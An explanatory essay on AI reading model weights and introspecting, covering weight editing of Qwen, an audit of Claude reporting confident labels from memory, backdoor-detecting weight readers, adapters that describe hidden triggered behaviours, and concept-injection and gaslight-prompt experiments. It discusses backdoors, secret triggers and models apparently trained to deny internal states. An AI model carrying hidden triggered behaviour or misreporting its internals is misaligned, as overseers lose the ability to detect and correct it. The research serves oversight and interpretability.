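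The most publicised result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million parameters. Astra raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights, without reading them one by one. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the method from the published logs.

Qwen tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of space. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of it that loops. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the activations for each kind, and took the difference between the two averages. It then scaled the result to get u, a list of 1,024 numbers that describes how Qwen's activations shift when it loops.

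Astra then looked for the weights that cause the shift. In each layer that it edited, a block of weights has 3,584 columns, and the layer's output is a mixture of those columns. The product uᵀwⱼ measures how far column wⱼ pushes the model towards looping. Astra replaced each chosen column with

wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u.

Setting α to 1 removes the push, while setting it to 6 reverses the push and makes it five times as strong, so a column that pushed by 0.2 would push by −1.0. Astra finally applied α = 6 to 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column holds 1,024 numbers, so this changed 131,072 weights.

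Astra's explanation was tested on practice problems. Accuracy started at about 9%. Removing the looping direction from every column in the two layers raised it to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. The final edit reached 55%. Astra's explanation therefore passed the kind of intervention test required of explanations in mechanistic interpretability.

The edit removed an obstacle and did not teach Qwen any mathematics. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

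Several critics object to the claim that Astra edited the weights "natively". Honnibal (2026) shows in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights without code only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Franzen puts the total effort at 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a service outage. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Barry replaced eight hours of Astra's trial and error with a standard optimisation method that takes a few minutes. Using Astra's direction u, the method did about as well as Astra while changing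 an eighth as many weights.

These objections undermine the idea that Astra has a new sense for weights, but they make the experiment more useful for deciding whether an AI system reading a model's parameters needs explanations. Although Astra had access to all 800 million parameters, it still looked for a short explanation of the fault ("this direction makes the model repeat itself"), tested it, and used it to choose the edit. Access to the parameters didn't replace explanation, at least for Astra. The explanation also used a human concept, repetition, but Wang and colleagues report that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, so it is unclear whether Astra would have arrived at that concept unaided.

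### An audit with altered networks

A model can name a network's task correctly by recognising something familiar, without reading the network's weights. For example, if a network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs, anyone who knows the field would guess CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, designed an audit to distinguish this kind of recognition from reading the weights.

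Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters on five datasets and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each prompt contained the formula for every layer, followed by every weight as text to three decimal places. It described the input as a colour image but left out the name of the dataset and the meaning of the outputs. Ahmed asked which dataset the network was trained on, and warned that several datasets share the same image size and number of outputs. Ahmed also asked Claude to give a low confidence if the weights did not support a specific answer. Claude had no tools and could not run the network.

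Given an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence. As evidence, it cited the signs of the weights in the last layer, which separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's standard order, those four outputs stand for vehicles and the other six for animals.

Ahmed then altered the network in two ways. The first moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes the numbering but makes the network no worse. The second scrambled the values within each block of weights, which destroys what the network learned.

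| Network | Accuracy | Claude's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Reordered outputs | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Shuffled weights | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

With the reordered network, Claude found the split in its new place, so it must have been reading the parameters. But it then said that the groups matched the standard order, and it misnamed all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, mistaking automobile and truck, for example, for deer and horse. A reader who had followed the computation from pixels to outputs could have recognised vehicles however the classes were numbered.

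With the shuffled network, Claude correctly reported that the split was missing and admitted that its guess was based partly on how common CIFAR-10 is. But it didn't notice the shuffling, and still claimed that the weights supported "colour natural images".

On other networks, Claude also combined sound arithmetic with interpretations that did not come from the parameters. It correctly inferred that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. Some layers keep a running average that starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each update, so after three updates 0.9³, or 0.729, of the starting value remains. Claude recognised values near that number. On networks trained on Japanese characters, it worked out that the images were grey, even though the prompt called them coloured, but it misidentified the dataset as MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten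 digits. It also misidentified all three fast-food classifiers as networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The clearest failure involved a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly found that one feature responded to green and favoured output 4. But Claude concluded with 70% confidence that the network recognised animals, and that output 4 meant "frog", when it meant trees.

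Ahmed concludes that Claude's reading combined local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets. This fits Claude's statements in several sessions that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. The memories don't explain everything, because Claude gave different answers for CIFAR-10 and Japanese-character networks when their shapes and the prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the weights alone.

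The audit doesn't cover Astra or weight editing, and most of its results come from single runs. Nobody asked Claude to compute a network's output for a particular image, which would have been the most direct test of whether it could trace the computation. Ahmed grants that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be infeasible for any reader. A version of Claude with Python might trace the middle layers easily, which would mean the problem was its mental arithmetic. So the audit doesn't refute the MIT results, but it does show that a correct name is weak evidence of understanding when the dataset is famous.

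A network's weights do not contain names for its outputs, so a reader has to get them from somewhere else. Claude took the names from memory and did not check them against the computation. This would be dangerous in an audit of the bank's credit network. The auditor might correctly find a feature that raises the risk score but call it "debt", because credit models usually measure debt, when the feature is really the applicant's postcode.

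### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special preparation for reading weights. Other researchers have trained language models for the purpose.

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to read networks with about 2,000. The method converts each row of a weight matrix into the kind of internal vector that the larger model normally uses for a word, rather than writing the weights out as text, and adds a tag for the matrix that the row came from. The larger model saw a different network at every training step, so it couldn't memorise any of them.

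Kabra and colleagues first trained the reader to predict a network's output from the network's weights and an input. When the reader had to calculate a whole block of the network in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45% because it relied on a shortcut. The block adds its result to its input, so a reader that ignored the weights and looked only at the input could score 45.1%. The researchers then split the work into five passes, each of which multiplied by one set of weights, and left the steps in between to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. The reader had received all the weights in both cases, but in the first it couldn't chain the operations together.

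They next trained a reader to answer questions about a network's health, such as whether it has units that never activate. They wanted to use it to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Its training included ten kinds of harmless fault and no backdoors. The reader then examined 50 clean networks and 50 with a standard backdoor. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. On a mixture of four attacks, including some built to evade detection, the AUROC was 0.81.

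A simple statistical detector scored 0.93 on the standard attack in that mixture, compared with the reader's 0.89, but only 0.45 on a fainter version, where the reader scored 0.77. The reader's main advantage is this more consistent performance, because an auditor rarely knows which attack to expect.

The reader's false alarm rate is a serious problem. At the setting that catches 94% of standard backdoors, the reader also flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about 9 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. Kabra and colleagues add that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not the mechanism itself.

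Starting from the reader that had learned to simulate networks made the diagnoses worse overall, with a score of 0.73 instead of 0.81. Reproducing a network's computation and judging its condition seem to be largely different skills. This counts against the idea that a system would know what is wrong with its own parameters just because it could simulate its own computation.

### Models that describe their own changes

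A language model that reads its own parameters would be far larger than these targets. Researchers have made the problem manageable by asking only about recent changes to the parameters. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a narrow set of examples, and the resulting changes are much simpler than the full set of parameters.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning. The researchers made thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change, and used them to train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Adding the adapter to a new fine-tuned version should make that version describe its own change.

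In the main experiment, each version was trained to steer its replies toward a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others with the question "What topic were you trained on?". An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 when the model was asked directly without it, and 1.38 when the topic was guessed from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked on kinds of trigger that were not in its training data.

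Its range was very narrow, however. Another adapter learned to summarise the news stories on which a model had been fine-tuned, and scored 4.22 on that task. When the researchers swapped the two adapters, the scores dropped to 1.25 and 1.22, about as low as those from asking the model directly. When they trained an adapter to report the three-digit code that sets off the hidden behaviour, it found the right code in none of 100 cases, for any of five models.

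Goel and colleagues suggest that finding what triggers a behavior may be a harder kind of problem than finding the behavior. For example, a program might print "yes" only when given one password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can print "yes", but may have no practical way to work out the password. Goel and colleagues call this partly speculation, but if it is right, a system could detect a dangerous behavior in itself without being able to identify the trigger, which an overseer would badly want to know.

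This method also doesn't give the model access to the parameters themselves, because the model never receives the altered weights as data. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights or only the activations that result from them.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) set a more demanding test. They trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B as a reader. To read a change, they temporarily added it to the reader's weights and asked a general question, such as what the model had just learned, that gave no hint of the subject. The changes were either new facts or new habits, with 8,592 of each in the training data. They kept only facts that the original model couldn't state before the change but could state afterwards. They also included empty changes and random noise, so that the reader would learn to report when there was nothing to find.

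Success rates were low even by a generous standard, which counted an unseen change as readable if a judge accepted at least one of 100 generated descriptions. The reader described 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. It extracted some information in other cases. On average, it gave the correct description about 13% higher probability per token when it had the matching change than when it had another change of the same type.

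Chen and colleagues could use that faint signal without any description. They wrote down a behaviour they wanted, calculated which changes to the weights would make the reader more likely to describe itself that way, and applied changes of this kind to the original Qwen model. When the target was safer behaviour, deleting a small share of the weights raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 57.9% to 64.1%. With the opposite target, the rate fell to 55.4%. A related edit raised the model's score on a test of using software tools from 41.69% to 44.60%.

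The effects are modest, but they show that a reader can have information about weights that is good enough to guide an edit long before it can reliably put that information into words. The process still started with human language, since the researchers chose the target by describing it in English.

### Models built for machine readers

Nobody designed these networks to be read. *Agentic-imodels* (May 2026) instead built predictive models meant for language models, rather than people, to read and use. It scored readability with 200 tests and found a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Agents that used the resulting models improved their results on BLADE, a data analysis benchmark, by 8% to 73%.

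The trade-off between accuracy and readability would not exist if a language model could read every description equally well. Machine readers evidently have limits too, and a shorter or clearer account helps them, as it helps people.

The winning descriptions were still text and formulas. For the bank, such a description might be "risk = 0.3 + 0.5 × debt − 0.2 × income", which a loan officer could read too. These human forms seem to have a practical advantage for readers trained on human text, but might not have it for other readers. Language models learned from human writing, so they already know how to use a formula, and they would have to learn any other notation from scratch. The reader in *Weight Oracles* did learn to read weights given as vectors that mean nothing to a person, and it answered some questions well. But it needed 29,000 training steps to do so for networks of 2,000 parameters.

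### The distance to a frontier model that reads itself

The largest network whose raw weights Astra read without using code had 172,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would be nearly six million times as large. The weight oracle was about 1.5 million times the size of its targets, an advantage that a system reading its own weights would not have. Kabra and colleagues expect their method to need too much compute beyond a few million parameters. They suggest compressing the weights first, but nobody has confirmed that the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

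With code, an AI system can analyze larger networks, as Astra did with Qwen, but it still has to know what to look for. Astra also had code in the sycophancy test, and it failed until it could observe the models running. Overseers worry most about subtle faults that no one has named, but the fault in Qwen was conspicuous and the prompt had named it.

Depth makes parameters hard to read, as well as size. The weight oracle could multiply by any single set of weights but couldn't chain the steps together. Claude read the layers near a network's input and output but guessed at the ones in between, which make up nearly all of a frontier model.

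These limits may not last. Honnibal, though critical of the MIT team's claims, thinks AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed all of the team's tasks. But none of these experiments gave a model all of its own parameters. The closest any of them came to self-reading was when a model described one recent, deliberately simple change to itself, and it had first been trained on thousands of similar changes.

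## What language models can report about their own internal states

Language models often answer questions about themselves, such as why they refused a request or how they added two numbers. They answer fluently even though they have never read their own parameters, and some of their answers are wrong. Researchers have tried to find out where these answers come from and whether any of them depend on what happens inside the model.

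### Three sources of a self-report

A model can answer questions about itself from what it learned in training. For example, it may describe itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the model makes this true statement without inspecting its own architecture.

A model can also read its own output. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it keeps returning to the subject of the sea. After a few sentences the model may remark that it keeps doing this, but anyone reading the conversation could make the same remark.

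Finally, an answer may depend on the model's current activations through a route inside the network. Only this kind of report counts as *introspection*, in which a system reports its own internal states by a route that depends on those states. Introspection is most useful to an overseer when it involves *privileged access*, which means the system has information about its states that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

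None of these sources gives a model access to its parameters. A model recalls a fact about itself much as it recalls the capital of France, without reading the parameters that store it. Its output is only text, and its activations, though closer to the parameters, don't reveal them. For example, the bank's made-up debt unit would still have given 1.2 for the first applicant if its weights had been 1.6 and 0.6 instead of 2.0 and 1.5. Even if the network could report every activation for this applicant, the report would cover only what it had computed about her, not what it would compute about her neighbour.

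### Predicting and describing their own choices

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same responses. According to Lindsey, the models that predicted themselves did better, which looks like privileged access because the other models had also learned from examples of the behaviour.

Models' success at predicting their own answers could have less impressive explanations than introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model could work out the answer it would give and then read off the property it was asked about. This uses information that an observer lacks, but the model gets it by running itself, not by examining how it works. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) argue that a model predicts similar models well, and that it is most similar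 to itself. In their tests of models' judgments about language, similarity explained most of the advantage models had in predicting themselves.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) gave models something to report that they couldn't guess. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each of whom was shopping for one kind of thing, such as flats or refrigerators. Every character had five secret weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. Take a simpler case with two attributes, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a character gives noise a weight of −80 and size a weight of 40, a flat with noise 0.5 and size 0.9 scores

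−80 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9 = −4.

A quieter, smaller flat with noise 0.2 and size 0.5 scores 4, so the character prefers it. The models were given 5,000 such choices but not the weights used to calculate the scores.

The models learned to choose well, and the weights implied by their choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the secret weights. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation how heavily the models had weighted each attribute, the answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 on new kinds of product. It also raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 for preferences that nobody had trained into the models.

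This is good evidence that models can describe what they have learned, but it doesn't show how they do it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have stored a fact such as "this character hates noise" during fine-tuning and later recalled it without monitoring any decision.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained open models on the same task to look for the mechanism. They saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. In an early copy, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its self-reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. So the early copy had preferences in its parameters that governed its choices, but it couldn't report them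 accurately.

The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the information. When the researchers removed the newly trained weights layer by layer, the later copy responded five or six layers earlier than the early one. They suspect that the machinery for putting knowledge into words works at a certain depth and can use only information available by that layer. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that couldn't report accurately after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate.

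They also measured how much the same weights matter for both choosing and reporting. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't certify an individual model. An accurate model with a low score might be making up a report that happens to be right.

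### Injecting a concept

Lindsey took a more direct approach, changing a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected a change. With this technique, called concept injection, the researcher knows the right answer in advance.

To represent bread, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations of one layer as the model read "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for the same request with other words. The result is a list of numbers, v. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and replaced that layer's activations h with

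h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The text was the same whether or not Lindsey injected anything.

To succeed, a model had to say that it noticed an injected thought, name it correctly, and report noticing it before mentioning the word. The last requirement rules out cases where the model infers the thought from what it has already written, such as a sentence about bread. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 randomly chosen words. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Under injection, the model still answered "no" to unrelated questions where that was the correct answer, so the injection had not simply made it more agreeable.

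In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful reports contain claims that nobody can check. When the injected concept was "constellations", the model described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing, but the experiment supports only the conclusion that the model detected and named the concept.

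Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier activations even when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's own answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the activations before the inserted answer, the model more often claimed the word as its own and invented a reason for it, much as people sometimes do. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect. The model's response evidently depended on a record of what it had been about to say, which the earlier injection had falsified.

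This worked best at a layer just past the middle of the network, while detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that the model probably has several narrow mechanisms and no general faculty for inspecting thoughts.

### Training a model to explain its activations

Training models to report on their internal states might improve their reports. Barez and colleagues list self-interpreting models among six main directions in research on the internal workings of neural networks. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to explain one target, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared them to see which explained it best.

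In the main task, each model had to describe a feature, which is a direction in the target's activations that responds to some kind of text. For example, "city names" is a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The researchers fed the feature to the explainer in place of a word and trained it to reproduce an automated method's descriptions. They then tested it on new features, where an AI judge compared its descriptions with the existing ones, and on ordinary activations, where they measured how well its descriptions predicted which words would trigger them. The scores below are out of 100.

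| Explainer | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (another family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target model explained its ordinary activations far better than a related model almost nine times its size did. Li and colleagues found similar advantages when models predicted how changing the activations, or removing part of the input, would alter the target's answer. They interpret these advantages as privileged access by the target to its own internal states.

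But the predecessor did just as well as the target, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The larger model's score on new features also rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to convert the target's activations into its own format. Singh and colleagues conclude that self-explanation has an advantage because a model already works in its own format, while any other model has to translate. The explainer never had to detect anything about itself as it ran, because the researchers gave it the feature as an input.

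### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues don't deny that models sometimes report accurately, but they set two conditions for saying that a model introspects in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which means it must be impossible to recover the reported facts from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation, such as "my answer was a guess", that is about another of the model's representations.

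Second-order computation requires more than using a representation. A model that classifies a film review as hostile uses its activations to do so, but nobody thinks it is introspecting about them. An engineer could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, and the rule might be very reliable without monitoring anything as an internal state.

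Some apparent successes fail the test of privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, and the models learned to label new sentences. The sentences described everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and some of the labels largely tracked whether the act was wrong. A model could therefore get those labels right by judging the act. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral judgments before computing the labels. The new labels still reflected a real property of the activations, but one that no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

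They also built simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network processed it. In one task, a model had to predict, from three possible answers, how strongly its own knowledge had held up against a false claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. This result shows that the task can't establish privileged access. It doesn't show that the model used the same shortcut, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from only 30.

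Song and colleagues made a similar demand in a dispute about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) had proposed that an accurate self-report is introspective if the state it describes helped to cause it, and had considered models that infer their own temperature. Song and colleagues objected that a model could do this by reading its own text, as anyone else could. They would call a self-report introspective only if the model's method were more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds Song and colleagues' definition more compelling. Temperature illustrates their objection especially clearly because it takes effect only after the network has scored the possible next words, so the activations contain no trace of it except through words the model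 has already produced.

### A prompt that resembles an injection

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. But in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate these two claims, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "The answer to everything is sushi".

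Google's Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the trials that had one, and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. The researchers then told models about both kinds of manipulation and asked them to choose between them. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
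| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The answers aren't random, because the model answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. But after a real injection, it named the prompt as the cause almost as often as the injection, even though the prompt was visible to it and contained nothing suspicious. The other models also failed to tell the two manipulations apart reliably.

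Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. They also say that passing the test wouldn't prove second-order computation, since a simple detector could in principle learn to distinguish the two manipulations.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) questioned the other half of Lindsey's result, that models can name the injected concept. They found that open models can often tell that something happened but name the wrong concept, often a common word. They think models detect the injection partly because it makes ordinary text seem improbable, and the models react to text that looks out of place. Lindsey saw something similar after injecting random numbers or the reverse of a concept. When the models claimed to notice a thought, they said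 it was about "mirror", "water" or "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern.

### How the detection works

A simpler worry is that an injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, and in small models it does. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections into Llama-3.1-8B raised the tendency to answer "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or plain facts.

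In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models where a concept had been injected instead of asking a yes-or-no question. They marked ten positions in a text and injected the concept at one of them or at none. Guessing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. Three small models averaged 54%, 44% and 66%, but they did worse than chance when the researchers injected random numbers of the same size instead. Putting the concept's name into the text without an injection had little effect, which partly answers the worry about prompts.

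The scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms also varied widely. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

In each model, Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group, of 32 heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. The other, of one or two heads, influences which position it names. When they reset the larger group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the information about the position was still there.

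*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification with evidence from Gemma-3-27B. By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model to answer "no" when asked about injected thoughts. Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of other features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. Resetting the top gates to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also measured how often the model could name the injected concept when it was made to assume there was one. The same reset lowered that rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

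So the reports do depend on internal states, through a mechanism more complicated than a bias towards "yes". Researchers still dispute whether that amounts to introspection. The mechanism seems to detect anomalies, as Singh and colleagues suspected. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the anomaly by an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words. Either way, a detector that responds to both altered networks and odd prompts can give an overseer reason to look more closely, but it can't identify the cause.

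### Why the reports come in human language

The models in these experiments reported in English words, numbers or labels. They had learned from human writing, the researchers asked in English, and Li and colleagues trained their explainers to imitate English descriptions.

Training also affects whether a model reports anything. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues could test another model at each stage of training, and it detected thoughts reliably only after its developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn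 to deny having thoughts. The wording of the question also affects what a model reports. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected thought.

A system's information about itself has a different form before the system puts it into words, and the system can evidently use it in that form. Gemma's detector adds up a huge number of weak signals, and no small group of them is essential. The early copy in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment used its preferences in every choice it made but couldn't state them. Opus 4.1 used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant to say "bread", although nobody had asked it to describe them. The fact that models explain themselves in English is therefore weak evidence that they need English explanations for their own purposes.

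A model's report can be accurate even if people can't read it. Atkinson and colleagues point out that their measure of shared weights would still apply if a model reported its preferences in a language we don't speak.

However, these experiments can't show how much a model could report about states that have no human name. Lindsey injected "bread" and "justice" because a judge can check whether a model names them. There was no correct answer to compare with a model's report that a list of random numbers was about Pennsylvania.

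## What asking for an explanation assumes about minds

When an applicant asks a human loan officer why he turned her down, he might answer, "I thought you already owed too much, and I didn't want the bank to lose its money." Both of them are making four assumptions. The first is that the refusal had reasons, which the officer can separate from everything else that was going on in his head. The second is that he can state those reasons as beliefs and goals, and the third is that he knows what they were. The fourth is that the applicant shares his concepts, so that "owed too much" means roughly the same to both of them.

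People make the same assumptions when they ask a neural network to explain itself. Philosophers and psychologists have found reasons to doubt all four, even for humans.

### Whether decisions have separable reasons

In 1977 the computational psychologist David Marr suggested that some phenomena depend on so many processes acting at once that their interaction "is its own simplest description". Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks that both deep neural networks and people are like this. Every operation in such a system is computable, but nobody can follow how the operations add up to a decision.

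Even two factors can be hard to separate into distinct reasons. Suppose that a network refuses applicants only if they have both a high debt and a new job, and that one applicant has both. She would have got the loan if either fact had been different, so each was decisive. SHAP, which divides credit among inputs, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added. Debt has no effect if added first and the full effect if added second, so it gets half the credit, as does the new job. This division is fair, but it hides the fact that neither factor mattered without the other. In *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023) criticise SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods for handling such interactions badly.

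The real reason here, "high debt in a new job", is still short. But if thousands of factors interact, an accurate statement of the reasons may be nearly as long as the computation. So some decisions may not have reasons that can be separated out, and asking "why?" doesn't reveal whether a particular decision does.

### A theory of thoughts that came before reports of them

Stating reasons as beliefs and goals seems natural because people seem able to find their own beliefs and goals just by looking inward. Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, told a story in which people gain this ability last.

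He imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects, about what one another's words meant, and about whether those words were true. They also had rough theories about unobserved causes, but they had no concept of a thought inside a person. One of them, a genius called Jones, noticed that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. One hungry man might say that there is food in front of him and then eat it, while another might eat without a word. Jones proposed that something like speech goes on inside both men and causes them to eat.

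Jones's theory resembles the kinetic theory of gases, which explains pressure by the movements of unseen molecules. Jones models thoughts on ordinary speech. Thoughts, like sentences, can be about things, but they make no sound and involve no hidden tongue. The theory leaves open what thoughts consist of, so they could turn out to be events in the brain.

At first, people apply the theory to each other. If Tom sees Dick look at the clouds and pick up an umbrella, he can conclude that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports it, and frowning when it doesn't. Eventually Dick gives fairly reliable reports without observing his own behaviour. Sellars says that the language of the theory has then "gained a reporting role".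 Dick now has privileged access to his thoughts, but he describes them in concepts that other people taught him, and they can still check his reports against what he does.

Sellars's story, which he calls a myth, shows that a mind could learn to report its own states accurately even if it started with no concepts for them. The story is not evidence about how people really came to talk about thoughts.

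Some training of language models closely resembles Jones's applause. Researchers who fine-tune a model on accurate self-reports can reward only reports they know how to check, so the model learns to report in the researchers' vocabulary, whatever form its internal states have. But Dick had to learn the theory from Jones, whereas a language model has already read a huge number of sentences in which people describe their thoughts. It can produce a plausible self-report before anyone has trained it to connect such reports to its own states.

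### Introspecting in the language of neuroscience

Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates the story as a conditional: if people with certain resources learned a certain theory and were trained in a certain way, they would acquire a new concept. The same conditional can be applied to other theories. Jones modelled thoughts on speech because he could observe speech. Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, asked what would happen if people learned the concepts of a completed neuroscience instead.

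Churchland thinks people could learn to introspect using the concepts of neuroscience. He compares introspection to perception. A child hears a symphony as one seamless voice, but forty years later, as a conductor, he hears separate chords and can name them. His ears haven't improved, but he has learned concepts for differences they could always detect. In Churchland's view, the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and feelings is also a learned theory, and a fairly simple one. With enough practice, people could replace it and report dopamine levels or the firing rates of particular neural pathways as directly as a musician reports a chord.

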